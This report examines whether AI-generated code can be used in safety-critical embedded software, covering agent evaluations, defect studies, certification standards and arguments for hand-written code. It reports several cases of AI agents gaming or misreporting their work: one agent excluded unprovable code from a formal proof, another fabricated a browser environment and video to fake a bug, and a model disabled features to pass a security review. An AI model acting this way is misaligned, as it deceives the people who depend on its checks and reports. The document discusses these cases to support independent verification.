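*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) set agents five control tasks with simulated industrial equipment. For a pressure vessel, the controller had to open the vent whenever the door opened, never run the compressor with the vent open, and stop relying on sensor readings that were too old. When agents had to test their own work before a single submission, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts and GPT-5.4-mini in eight. GPT-5.4's one failure was on a filter tank, where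 the controller had to count clear readings, wait 400 milliseconds before draining, and start again if the water turned cloudy.

The researchers also describe how an agent's own tests can mislead it. In the easiest task, a pump must start when the level is below 30, stop when it is above 80, and otherwise stay as it was. An agent might test levels of 20 and 90 and never check what happens in between.

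Neither study had engineers do the same tasks, so we can't tell from the pass rates whose code is safer. The nearest comparison between people and recent models is Ron and colleagues' repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment. The share of accepted versions that never failed was higher for the agents than for the students. But researchers have written about this specification and its typical faults for forty years, and the models may have been trained on some of that work.

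### What carries over from competitions to controllers

A competition program reads its input, prints an answer and stops. It has no sensors that can fail, doesn't need to remember earlier readings and never has to be maintained, so the faults in the light sensor and filter tank tasks would never appear in Mahmud and colleagues' data. Their human baseline is also a poor guide to the code AUMOVIO's engineers would write, because contestants write quickly and have little reason to include safety checks. For example, reading beyond the end of an array was more common in the human programs than in the models' programs.

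Findings about mistakes in using the language itself apply better to safety-critical software. Sanitizers reported integer overflows in about 5% of the models' compiled programs and 0.7% of the human ones. A controller's millisecond counter can overflow in the same way, so a team that uses these models should test all arithmetic with the largest permitted values. The exact rates won't carry over, because competition organisers often choose huge inputs to catch such mistakes, while a temperature sensor may report only a few hundred different values.

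### Defects per line

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) is the largest comparison of human and generated code. It compares 787,562 Python, Java and C functions from public projects with versions that three AI assistants wrote from the functions' descriptions. In Python and Java, the generated code had more security warnings, and more severe ones. In C, the language closest to embedded work, the human code had more severe memory warnings. These findings all come from static analysis, which distinguished poorly between human and generated code in Mahmud and colleagues' study.

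The generated functions were also only about half as long, which makes defects per line a misleading measure. If an engineer writes a function in 100 lines and a model writes it in 50, each with one fault, the model's code has twice as many faults per line but the product is no worse. The model's version may be shorter because it leaves out the code that handles a broken sensor, and analysers don't count missing code as a fault.

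Improta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 of their tasks and found defects in about two thirds of the results and security problems in about a third. They chose tasks on which earlier code had many warnings, so these rates don't describe the model's usual output.

### Would review and tests catch them?

A product should be judged by how many faults remain after all the checks. Overflows and memory errors are relatively easy to catch, because sanitizers and proofs target them directly. *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (Sriram, Pradhan and Saha, 2026) fed the findings of analysis tools back to CodeLlama 7B, an old and small model, and cut the share of its C programs with security defects from 49% to 19%. The real improvement may be smaller, because one of the tools that guided the repairs also counted the remaining defects.

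The wrong control bit in the light sensor program is harder to catch. The program compiles, its output looks normal, and a reviewer would have to compare the bit with the sensor's data sheet to find the error. A test that changes the input exposes it, but someone has to think of that test. Zhao and colleagues found that the weaker checks in earlier research, compiling the code or reading the messages it prints, would have accepted 25% to 39% of the broken programs.

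Improta and colleagues worry that reviewers have learned to look for the mistakes people make and may overlook those of models. A second model may not catch those mistakes either. *PROBE* (2026) had ten frontier models search old versions of software for bugs and compared their findings with the bugs that the maintainers later fixed. The models agreed with one another but not with the maintainers. The models may still have been right, since maintainers leave many bugs unfixed. But the result suggests that a human reviewer and a model will together find more bugs than two models would.

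### One model, many products

An engineer's bad habit affects one person's code, but thousands of companies may use the same model and repeat its mistakes. All five chatbots in Umer's study broke the same MISRA rule, which requires an explicit conversion after shifting the bits of a small integer. When Ron and colleagues compared faulty versions of their program across programming languages, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs in 81 of 146 pairs. Better models may not solve this. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed less like other models, but programs by the same strong model still tended to fail together, especially on extreme inputs.

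Suppose 100 manufacturers need the same function, and each version has a 1% chance of containing a particular fault. If the faults are independent, on average one product will have it. If all 100 use the same model, and it always solves the task in the same way, there is a 99% chance that no product has the fault and a 1% chance that every product does. The average number of faulty products is the same, but the second case could mean an industry-wide recall. Real models vary between runs, and human programmers share some mistakes too, so the actual risk lies between these two cases.

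Nobody appears to have published fault rates for AI-written code in safety-critical products in service. General Motors' figure of nearly 90% is for how much code AI writes, not how often that code fails, and AUMOVIO's trial lasted only two weeks. If a model put the same fault in several companies' code, the first company to find it could warn the others what to look for, as already happens with compiler faults. The others could act on the warning only if they had recorded which model wrote which code.

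## What do certification standards require of AI-generated code?

Without fault rates from products in service, a manufacturer can't show that a model's code is reliable enough to use unchecked. The main safety standards don't require it to, provided it checks the code. The rule that decides most cases is that a company must qualify a tool if it relies on the tool's output without verifying it. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it can be trusted without that check.

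Suppose a script calculates the constants for the robot arm's noise filter. The script needs qualification unless an engineer recalculates every constant before it goes into the program. Without that check, a fault in the script could delay the stop signal.

*Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, explains how the rule works for aircraft. The forum is a user group of the two bodies that publish the aviation standards, and its papers are not official guidance. Aerospace projects typically don't qualify their compilers, even though compilers have bugs, because they test the compiled program.

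### Aircraft: three criteria and five levels

DO-178C divides tools into three groups, called criteria, by what a fault in the tool could do. The criterion and the software's integrity level determine a tool qualification level, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out what each level requires.

| Criterion | Example | DAL A | DAL B | DAL C | DAL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
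| 1. The tool's output becomes part of the software, so the tool could insert an error | Code generator | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. The tool could miss an error, and the team uses its result to drop a different check as well | Proof tool that replaces some tests | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could miss an error, and its result replaces only the check it automates | Checker for coding rules | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

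The same tool can fall under criterion 2 or 3, as Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*. Suppose an analyser reports that a program can never divide by zero. If a team uses the report instead of searching the source for possible divisions by zero, criterion 3 applies. If the team also drops the tests that would have exposed such an error, criterion 2 applies. DO-178C relies on several overlapping checks, so a team that removes one has to justify greater confidence in the tool.

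A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software. TQL-5 requires no records of how the tool was developed, so a user can qualify a bought tool without the supplier's help. At every level, qualification covers one tool on one project. Another project can reuse much of the evidence but must show that it still applies.

### Cars and machinery

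Under ISO 26262, engineers grade two things. Tool impact is TI1 if a fault in the tool could neither put an error into a safety-related product nor hide one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1, TD2 or TD3, depending on whether the engineers have high, medium or low confidence that the rest of their process would prevent or catch the tool's mistakes. The two grades give a tool confidence level (TCL):

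| | TD1 (high) | TD2 (medium) | TD3 (low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL3, for ASIL D software, the standard highly recommends testing the tool against its own requirements or developing it under a safety standard. It gives less weight to a tool's good record in earlier projects.

A language model that writes brake software is clearly TI2, so its level depends on how well the company's later checks would catch its errors. The company needs evidence of this, and tests alone may not be enough. In Dristi and Dwyer's study, about a fifth of the AI rewrites that changed a program's behaviour passed all of its existing tests. A company with similar tests and no other checks would struggle to justify TD1.

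IEC 61508 classifies tools by what they produce, regardless of how that output is later checked. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can contribute to the executable program. T2 tools test or verify the program. T3 tools, such as compilers and code generators, produce output that becomes part of the program. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, uses the same three classes. If an editor contains a model that completes lines of code, the model belongs in T3 because those lines go into the program.

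For a T3 tool, the company needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. Without that evidence, it needs effective measures to control the failures that the tool's mistakes could cause. The standard gives the example of generating a second, different version of the code so that the system can detect when the two disagree. Two versions from the same model would be a weak safeguard, since programs by the same model tend to fail on the same inputs.

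### One function from a qualified generator

A thrust reverser directs an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. Deploying it in flight can be catastrophic, so suppose its control software is DAL A. One requirement is that the reverser may deploy only if the aircraft is on the ground and the throttle is at idle.

In SCADE, a design tool sold by Ansys, an engineer draws this as a diagram in which two inputs enter an AND block and one output leaves it. SCADE's code generator, KCG, then translates the diagram into C. In simplified form, the result is:

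```c
permit = on_ground && throttle_idle;
```

KCG has a fixed translation rule for each kind of block. To qualify such a generator at TQL-1, its developers write down all the rules, verify them and test that the generator follows them. Pothon says the aim is for the code to contain what is in the diagram.

The team then no longer has to review the C code against the diagram and the coding rules, or trace each line back to a requirement. AdaCore's *TQL-1 Qualification of a Model-Based Code Generator* (2016) adds that qualification can remove or automate some of the detailed tests and coverage measurements. For example, the team can test the generator once, on a representative set of diagrams, instead of testing the code for every diagram in every release. This works because a rule that translates an AND block correctly in one diagram will do the same in the next.

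According to Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Space Software with ECSS-E-ST-40C and ECSS-Q-ST-80C*, which describes the equivalent European rules for spacecraft, KCG's users may leave the generated source unverified only if they don't modify it. An engineer who corrects one line by hand has to check the new code.

Even if nobody edits the generated code, the team still has to establish its worst-case running time and stack use, confirm that the generator processed every diagram, and verify the diagrams themselves. If the engineer draws an OR block by mistake, KCG will translate it correctly into code, and the reverser could deploy during a descent with the throttle at idle.

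These savings require a great deal of work in advance from the generator's maker. The certification company TÜV SÜD qualified KCG at TCL3 for ASIL D software, as Embedded Computing Design reports. KCG's makers developed it under IEC 61508. In a hazard analysis of the tool itself, they identified dozens of ways it could fail, then assigned countermeasures to its developers, installers and users. Ansys sells a kit of evidence for qualifying KCG in aircraft, cars, railways and industrial systems, which spreads the cost over many customers.

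A company can also build a generator for its own use. Thales wrote one that turns structured data files into source code for a DAL B avionics system and qualified the generator at TQL-2, according to Aviation Today's *Thales Develops, Verifies Autocode Generator Using AdaCore Tool* (2017).

### The same function from a language model

If an engineer instead gives the requirement to a language model in English, the model may well return the same line of C. It may also add code that treats a missing signal from the landing gear as "on the ground", which the requirement doesn't mention. To use the output without checking it, the company would have to qualify the model at TQL-1, like KCG.

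It would first need a complete list of the rules the model uses to turn its input into C. No such list exists, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. Nobody can look up how the model will handle the words "on the ground", or verify that it handles them correctly in general.

Testing can't fill the gap as it does for KCG. A correct translation of one requirement is little evidence that the next will be correct, and even replacing a word with a synonym can change the output. Repeatable generation would let the company rerun its tests and get the same results, but it wouldn't supply the missing rules.

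TQL-1 also requires the tool's developers to measure structural coverage of the tool's own code. The program that runs a language model consists mainly of arithmetic on large tables of numbers and executes much the same code for every prompt. A few prompts could therefore achieve nearly full coverage, but this would provide almost no evidence that the numbers in the tables are right. The robot arm's lookup table had the same problem with only eight entries.

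The supplier would have to cooperate as well. According to Pothon, the supplier of a commercial tool is responsible for its development and nearly all its verification. An AI company would need design standards, detailed requirements and verification records for the model. Each change to the model would require analyzing which evidence was still valid, and some hosted models change without notice.

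A record of successful use does not solve this problem. DO-330 allows service history as evidence, but Pothon describes using it to raise a checking tool from TQL-5 to TQL-4, which is still much less strict than TQL-1. A model that its supplier replaces after a few months also has little time to build up a record.

The practical route is to leave the model unqualified and treat its output as unverified code. The company then has to meet every objective that applies to the code, as it would if a new employee had written it. Wei and colleagues write that "vibe coding", by which they mean accepting generated code with minimal review, offers no path to certification under DO-178C, IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. Their conclusion doesn't extend to generated code that has passed all the required checks.

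| Check | Qualified generator | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the diagram or written requirement | Needed | Needed |
| Review the C against it | Covered by qualification | Needed |
| Check the C against coding rules | Covered by qualification | Needed |
| Trace the C to requirements | Covered by qualification | Needed |
| Test the detailed requirements | Partly covered | Needed |
| Measure structural coverage, including MC/DC at DAL A | Partly covered | Needed |
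| Establish running time and stack use | Needed | Needed |

### Using other tools to check the model's code

Tools can do some of this checking. A company can use a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one, for example by running a qualified rule checker on the model's C. A proof tool can also supply part of the evidence, since aviation has a supplement to DO-178C for formal methods.

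Pothon lists the requirements for such an arrangement. The checker must cover the objectives the team wants to satisfy and run under the conditions for which the team qualified it. The two tools should not share a component whose fault could affect both, and the unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with the checker.

That last condition matters more with coding agents than with traditional code generators, which write their files and stop. An agent may have access to the checker's settings, and when one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some code, it excluded that code from the proof. A company can prevent this by running the final check on a machine that the agent can't reach. Zinovyeva and colleagues add that a generator and a checker from the same family of models could miss the same defect. They recommend independent checkers, human approval, and logs of the prompts, models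 and analysis reports.

A model could also write the tests, and it needs no qualification for that either if people verify them. Otherwise, criterion 3 would usually apply, and TQL-5 looks achievable because it has 14 objectives and doesn't require development records. But the company would still have to define what the model does and show that it does this reliably in normal use. This may be feasible for a narrow task, such as converting a table of inputs and expected results into test scripts. It would be much harder to support a claim that the model finds every important test case.

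### What the company saves

Using a model mainly saves the time a programmer would have spent writing the C. At the higher integrity levels, this can be a small part of the work. DO-178C calls for low-level requirements detailed enough that a programmer can write the source from them without further information. By the time the model receives the thrust reverser task, someone has decided what the code should do when the landing-gear signal is missing. If the model makes such a decision, the team has to detect it, then either write a requirement for it and have the safety engineers assess it, or remove the code.

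Suppose writing code takes 15% of a project's hours and verifying it takes 50%. A model that eliminated the writing time would save 15% of the project's hours. If the engineers needed 20% longer to verify code that none of them had written, the saving would fall to 5%. A model that also drafted the tests and the links to requirements could save more, but someone would have to verify those drafts too.

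A qualified generator may therefore save more than a language model for functions that engineers can express as diagrams, although the generator accepts only diagrams and the model accepts almost any input. The two can also be combined, in which case a model could draft the diagram, engineers could verify it, and KCG could generate the C. The company would then rely on the unqualified tool only for a diagram that engineers check anyway.

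### What regulators and standards bodies have said

In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applied the existing rule to AI. Tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. "Fully" rules out checking a sample of the functions a model writes and trusting the rest. The statement covers AI-based tools in general and doesn't mention code. It also isn't binding, because EASA offered the paper as a contribution to discussion.

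EASA is still working on the subject. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of EASA's plan for 2024 to 2027.

The FAA, which regulates US aviation, published an AI roadmap in 2024. One of its principles is to treat AI as a tool rather than a human and to assign responsibility clearly. The agency doesn't appear to have published a policy on AI-written code for aircraft.

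Rozenau, a MISRA contributor, writes in *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges* (2025) that the committee holds code from language models to the same standards as human-written code because these models lack the deterministic guarantees that diagram-based generators provide. He says static analysis, peer review and unit testing are all mandatory. Rozenau works for Parasoft, which sells tools for that kind of testing.

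MISRA relaxes some of its advisory rules for code from diagram-based generators. eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* gives the example of rules against easily confused names, such as those that differ only in a letter l and a digit 1. Such rules don't matter if no person ever reads or edits the code. Reviewers have to read a language model's code, so the rules still apply to it. But MISRA (2025) warns that diagram-based generators can also produce C with undefined behaviour, so similar criteria can still apply to their output. That document defines automatic code generation as translation from a diagram and doesn't mention language models.

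Much of the other recent activity concerns AI that runs inside a product, rather than AI that writes the product's code. A neural network that recognises a runway produces new outputs during the flight, so its developers need evidence about its training data and its behaviour in fog. A language model that wrote the thrust reverser's C code does not run on the aircraft. The rules on trustworthy AI that EASA proposed in November 2025 deal mainly with AI in use, as does the draft guidance from EASA (2026) that extends its earlier work to more advanced automation.

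ED-324, a forthcoming aviation standard, is also about products. Its title in EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) refers to "Aeronautical Products Implementing AI". Publication was planned for the end of 2026, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), slides from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. The draft of ISO 22440, on AI and functional safety, is more relevant to generated code because, according to the same slides, it has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Until that standard is final, companies have to apply the general rules for tools.

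### Do the standards assume a human author?

Some engineers think the standards were designed for human-written code and so don't fit AI-written code. This is partly true of coding rules. For example, MISRA's rules against confusing names make sense only for human readers.

ISO 26262 and DO-178C both allow for automatically generated code. According to MISRA, the software part of ISO 26262 was written with both automatic code generation and manual coding in mind. For example, it permits some testing on the diagram from which code is generated, and requires engineers to run the diagram and the generated code on the same test cases and compare the results. DO-178C has a criterion for tools whose output becomes part of the software. Most of its objectives for source code concern the code and its relation to the requirements, so a reviewer can apply them without knowing who or what wrote the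 code.

The standards don't address anything between a programmer and a fixed translator. A language model interprets English as a programmer does, but the company can't train it, assess its competence or hold it responsible. This complicates DO-178C's requirement that, for the most critical software, someone other than the developer carry out many of the checks. If an engineer asks a model for a function and then reviews the result, the company might argue that the model was the developer and the engineer the independent reviewer.

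The FAA's principle supports the opposite reading. If the model is a tool, the engineer who used it is the developer, and a second engineer has to do the independent review. This reading is also safer, because an engineer who has misunderstood the requirement may put the misunderstanding into the prompt and then approve code that matches it.

### Certified products

None of the best-documented projects demonstrates a certified product containing AI-written code. Zinovyeva and colleagues did not record whether AUMOVIO's developers committed any generated code, General Motors' system is not due until 2028, and RunSafe named no products in its survey.

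AI-generated code could be in certified products without the public knowing. Aircraft manufacturers describe their tools in plans that they submit to the certification authority and seldom publish. The standards don't require a company to tell its customers which functions a model generated.

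## Which code should stay hand-written, and why?

None of the main safety standards requires a person to write any particular function, so a company that keeps some code hand-written does so by choice. Some of the reasons engineers give for this justify having a person write the code, but others justify only having a person understand it or having its checks come from a different source.

"Hand-written" needs a definition, since most editors complete words as the programmer types. Under the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors must declare a file that a coding assistant drafted and they then cleaned up, but not completed names, common boilerplate or mechanical renaming. By that standard, a function is still hand-written if the editor completed a variable name in it.

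### When checking costs more than writing

An infusion pump may have a sensor that sends a pulse each time the motor turns slightly. The software counts the pulses to work out how much of the drug the patient has received. At each pulse, the processor interrupts the main program, adds one to a 32-bit count and resumes the program.

Suppose the processor handles only 16 bits at a time, so the main program reads the upper half of the count and then the lower half. At 65,535 the upper half is 0. If a pulse arrives between the two reads, the count becomes 65,536, whose lower half is also 0. The program combines the two zeros and calculates that the patient has received nothing. The same error can happen at every multiple of 65,536, and the reading is always 65,536 too low.

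With 100 pulses a second, ten readings a second and a gap of a millionth of a second between the two steps, one pump would misread the count about once in two years of running. Tests would almost certainly miss this, but 10,000 pumps running day and night would together misread the count about 13 times a day. The faulty line of C looks ordinary, and to spot the fault a reviewer has to know how many bits the processor handles at once and which other function can interrupt this one. The fix is to block interrupts, copy the count and allow interrupts again. An engineer who has just designed the interrupt can write those three lines in a minute.

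Linux kernel developer Jarkko Sakkinen makes a similar case from his own work. He says that writing the code takes 1% to 5% of the time he spends on a change, and that he notices many problems while writing, even when his plan is sound. A model could therefore save him at most 5% of his time, and he would lose one of his chances to find mistakes. Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation writes in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026) that maintainers often need less effort to make a change themselves than to bring someone else's version up to standard. He was describing contributions in general, including those that people write.

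This argument is much weaker where a tool can do the checking. Philipp's agents wrote and proved an encryption component with a few hours of his supervision. A checker that flags unprotected data shared with an interrupt could find the pulse-count fault without anyone studying the line. Plenty of people have made the same mistake themselves. The argument is also weak for long, simple code, such as the code for a pump's menus, which may take weeks to write and much less time to check.

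### Does writing build understanding?

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that programmers mainly build a theory, meaning their knowledge of how a program relates to the world, why each part is the way it is and how to change it. In one of his examples, a team extending another team's compiler had full documentation and advice from the original team, but still proposed patches that ignored features of the existing design and would have spoiled its structure. The original team saw the problem immediately and suggested simple alternatives. Naur concluded that documents can't convey the whole theory, and that a program starts to die when the people who hold that theory leave.

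An O'Reilly article applies Naur's idea to generated code and cites an experiment by Anthropic Fellows with engineers who were learning new tools. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a comprehension test than those who coded by hand, with the largest drop in debugging. The experiment also suggested that engineers who questioned the model about its code kept more of their understanding. These test scores are weak evidence about how well a team would understand a brake controller it maintains for ten years.

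Writing code by hand also forces the programmer to make decisions. A developer quoted by Willison threw away an AI-written first version of a library because the code was so easy to change that design decisions were easy to put off, and it stayed confusing in the meantime. With STOP-01, a programmer writing the line that reads the stop signal has to decide what to do if the signal flickers. Someone reviewing the finished function may not notice that this decision was made.

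But hand-written code can also remain in a system after people have stopped understanding it. O'Reilly recounts how the trading company Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of code written entirely by people. Its engineers had reused a flag that also switched on code abandoned nine years earlier, which nobody had retested after a change in 2005. When they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from seven servers, they activated the old code there as well.

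The software engineer Sookocheff proposes "Human in the Core, AI in the Shell", in which a person writes or deeply understands the core of a system and leaves the rest to AI. He thinks writing at least part of the core is the best way to understand it, but doesn't insist on it. A company with a long-lived product also needs engineers who can still do this work later. O'Reilly cites a small observational study of doctors who routinely used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, the share of examinations in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Programmers may lose skills in the same way, which would be a reason to keep writing some critical code by hand even if a model could write it equally well.

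### What old code carries

Sultanik himself wrote the recursive function that Claude wrongly blamed for the crash in Vendetect. In his essay for Trail of Bits, he writes that months later he still found Claude's explanation plausible at first. He rejected the rewrite only after he saw the empty output and the failed unit tests. Vendetect had reported the real cause, an error from Git.

Sultanik compares changing such code with renovating a hundred-year-old building, where a contractor has to know which walls carry weight. His function was safe because of a fact about Git repositories that appeared nowhere in the code. The incident is good evidence for leaving working code alone until someone knows why it was written that way. It is weaker evidence that people should write new code by hand, because he had half forgotten his own reasons and tests exposed the mistake.

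Old code also has a record of use. Ayende points out in *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* that existing code, even if a model wrote it, has survived review, testing and real workloads, whereas a rewrite "has no validated quality yet". He adds that users come to depend on behaviour that nobody promised, such as the order of items in a file. If a component has run for 10 million hours without a dangerous failure, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3 failures per million hours. A rewrite starts again at zero hours unless engineers can prove that it refines the old version.

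That record applies only while the conditions stay the same. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its makers had reused software from an earlier machine, the Therac-20, which contained a similar fault. The Therac-20 had separate circuits that prevented overdoses, so its software seemed safer than it was, but the Therac-25 relied on the software alone.

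### Someone has to answer for the code

The engineer Cindy Sridharan, quoted in Huxiu's *开发者是否应阅读AI生成代码？* (2026), says that people who can't debug their code can't claim to own it, and that no customer who cares about reliability could trust them as a supplier. In *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?*, Mark Seemann (2026) warns that programmers could be personally punished for serious faults in code that a model wrote. He cites James Robert Liang, an engineer who went to prison for his part in Volkswagen's emissions scandal. But Volkswagen cheated deliberately, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would treat an honest mistake.

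Responsibility also doesn't depend on who typed the code, since an engineer who approves a release already answers for libraries that other people wrote. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) argues that a person needn't read every line but must take responsibility for the decision to ship. For a brake controller, that person should at least be able to explain what the code does when a sensor fails. Someone who reviewed the code carefully may explain this better than someone who wrote it five years ago.

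### Checks from a different source

Programs written by the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, so a model's tests are weak evidence about its own code. An agent can also produce misleading evidence. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking an agent to find the change that had introduced a bug. The agent named one and, when asked for proof, produced a convincing video of the program working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure.

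A second O'Reilly article recommends that, at least for critical code, the agent that wrote a change never be its only reviewer. Ayende doubts that a second agent solves the problem, because someone still has to specify unambiguously what the system should do. Code and tests can come from independent sources whether people or a model write the code. A model can write the tests for a controller that people wrote, and if a model writes the controller, the expected results can come from people or from an older program.

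These arguments point to a short list of candidates for hand-writing:

| Code | Reason for a person to write it | What weakens the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | Nothing earlier in the project can show that a requirement is wrong | A model can draft them and point out gaps |
| Test oracles | A wrong expected result can hide a fault in everything it judges | The old program or a simple formula may supply the answers |
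| Proof-checker kernels | Every proof depends on them | Several independent kernels can check the same proof |
| Safety monitors | They have to catch mistakes in code from another source | They are often small enough to prove correct |
| Interrupt and shutdown code | Its faults depend on timing and hardware, so tests often miss them | Tools can detect some of the common mistakes |

Specifications have the strongest case for staying hand-written. The programmer Sam Ruby, quoted in *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026), asks what people will "keep, edit and trust as the source of truth" once models write everything below it. He found that a program of about 60,000 tokens in Ruby, a concise language, grew to 4 million tokens when compiled into C. People can only approve what they have time to read. For a safety-critical function, someone who knows the machine has to decide, for example, that a 50 ms response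 is fast enough, whoever writes the requirement down.

### Relying on constraints instead of reading

People make mistakes too, and AI has found many in existing code, including that of the xv6 operating system and the proof assistant Lean. In May, AI-generated bug reports flooded the forum of SQLite, a widely used database library, and its creator, D. Richard Hipp, was fixing problems with "a flurry of commits", according to Willison (2026). The reports varied in quality, but Hipp's fixes suggest that many identified real bugs.

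Some experienced programmers have gone further and stopped reading their agents' code. Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book about writing readable programs, announced on 23 July that he read none of it, because that was the only way to benefit from the agents' speed. He relies instead on unit tests, executable tests written in plain language, coverage measurements and mutation testing. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes him comparing not reading the agents' code with not reading a compiler's output.

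The comparison is only partly fair, because a compiler has to preserve the meaning of its source, while Martin's agents only have to pass his checks. Most of those checks would be familiar to aerospace companies. His list doesn't include a review in which a second person compares the code with the requirement, and coverage and mutation scores can't replace that review.

Martin has since changed his position. According to *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026), he wrote on 19 August that controlling the agents was hard work that used all his engineering skills, even though he "barely" looked at the code. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) reports that by 12 October he had retreated from using this set of constraints. Because its best-known advocate revised it within three months, the method doesn't have the track record a manufacturer would want.

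Martin's announcement first made Seemann wonder how anyone could know that unread code was correct. He then reconsidered, because reading had never been a reliable way to know that either. Reviewers miss faults, and programmers forget to write tests. He concludes that a process run entirely by models only has to be better than one run by people. He sees no fundamental barrier to that, although he doesn't claim that it has happened. For safety-critical software, the difficulty is showing, without fault rates from products in service, that the process is better.

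Luu has seen one workflow with heavy testing and no review produce higher quality than any review-based workflow he knows of. Even after the fake video, he went on to use more agents. His account carries some weight because he spent ten years at a company with unusually thorough testing, but he doesn't give fault rates for the two approaches.

Aaron Stannard, in *Software 2.0*, describes a project that comes closer to safety-critical work. His program ShellSyntaxTree breaks a computer command into its parts, so that an AI assistant can tell whether its user has already approved that kind of command. A mistake could let the assistant run something the user never allowed. Stannard rarely reads the code, and gives three reasons why he can do without:

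- The task is narrow. The program only describes a command, and returns a warning if the command is too complex to analyse.
- Checking is cheap. Thousands of commands with known answers run in under a minute.
- Feedback is quick. Stannard also maintains the assistant, so he can collect mistakes from its use and add them to the tests.

A dose calculation could meet the first two conditions, but it couldn't meet the third in the same way, because a manufacturer can't wait to learn from patients which tests are missing. A simulator can replace some of that experience, but only for situations that someone thought to simulate. Stannard says that most projects don't meet his conditions and that people should read most AI-written code.

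The results also depend on the constraints the model is given. In an account quoted by Willison (2026), a team of game developers asked GPT-6 Astra to fix problems found in a security review, and the model switched off the insecure features. Similarly, a drug pump that never runs would pass every test for overdoses, so engineers also have to test that it delivers the drug.

The best reply to the case for hand-written code is that authorship isn't evidence of safety, since a person may write a function carefully or copy it from a website. Engineers can't check afterwards how carefully the author worked, but they can check a proof. A machine-checked proof that a function meets its specification holds whoever wrote the function, and rewriting the function by hand would add nothing to that guarantee. Hand-writing matters most for properties that no available proof or test covers well.

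### What open-source projects have decided

Under GCC's *AI Policy*, maintainers of the compiler, which many embedded-software teams use, decline "legally significant" contributions (generally more than about 15 lines) that contain or derive from a model's output. They may accept smaller ones if the contributor labels them. They may also accept AI-written test cases of any size, which gives the hand-written compiler a check from another source. The policy doesn't include reasons, but the main concern is probably copyright rather than faults, because "legally significant" is a term from the GNU project's copyright rules. GCC will review the policy by the start of 2027.

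Zig's rule is much stricter. Its *Code of Conduct* bans AI-generated code and text, and forbids using language models even to find bugs or correct spelling. Cro explains that the project treats a newcomer's first contribution as a bet on the person. Maintainers spend time helping newcomers in the hope of gaining contributors who know the code, think changes through and stay responsible for them. Most AI-based contributions had been poor bets. Some didn't compile, and some first-time contributors sent 10,000 lines. Cro calls this misuse of the tools but accepts that someone could use them well.

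Linux allows AI-written code, but the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires a person to review all of it, take full responsibility and sign the legal declaration that accompanies each change, which an AI agent may not sign. Contributors must understand everything they submit and be able to defend it, and maintainers may ask for extra tests or refuse generated code outright. Assistants face stricter rules for bug reports than most human contributors do. An assistant that finds a bug must try to reproduce it and write a fix, because maintainers were wasting time on unverified reports.

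Willison reports that SQLite does not accept code written by AI agents, though its developers welcome patches that demonstrate a possible fix. Like GCC, SQLite benefits from using AI for checks while people write its code.

These projects base their rules on concerns about copyright, responsibility, trust and demands on a few maintainers' time. None gives a measured fault rate as the reason, so the rules are little evidence of whether AI-written code is safe. Manufacturers of safety-critical products usually keep such rules in internal documents. General Motors evidently has no blanket ban, but its figure for AI-generated code doesn't show whether the company reserves any functions for people to write.

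### A simple controller that can take over

A company may not have to trust all of its code equally. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed an arrangement called Simplex in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A simple controller performs less well but is much easier to verify, and a monitor decides which of them is in charge. At regular intervals, the system does the following:

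1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety if that command ran until the next check.
3. If it could, the command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

Suppose the robot arm moves towards a worker at 1 metre per second. The simple controller can only brake, slowing the arm by 10 metres per second every second, and braking starts up to 50 ms after the monitor's check. If the arm's speed stays constant during the delay, it travels up to 5 cm before braking starts and another 5 cm while braking. A limit of 10 cm could therefore be too short if the arm speeds up during the delay.

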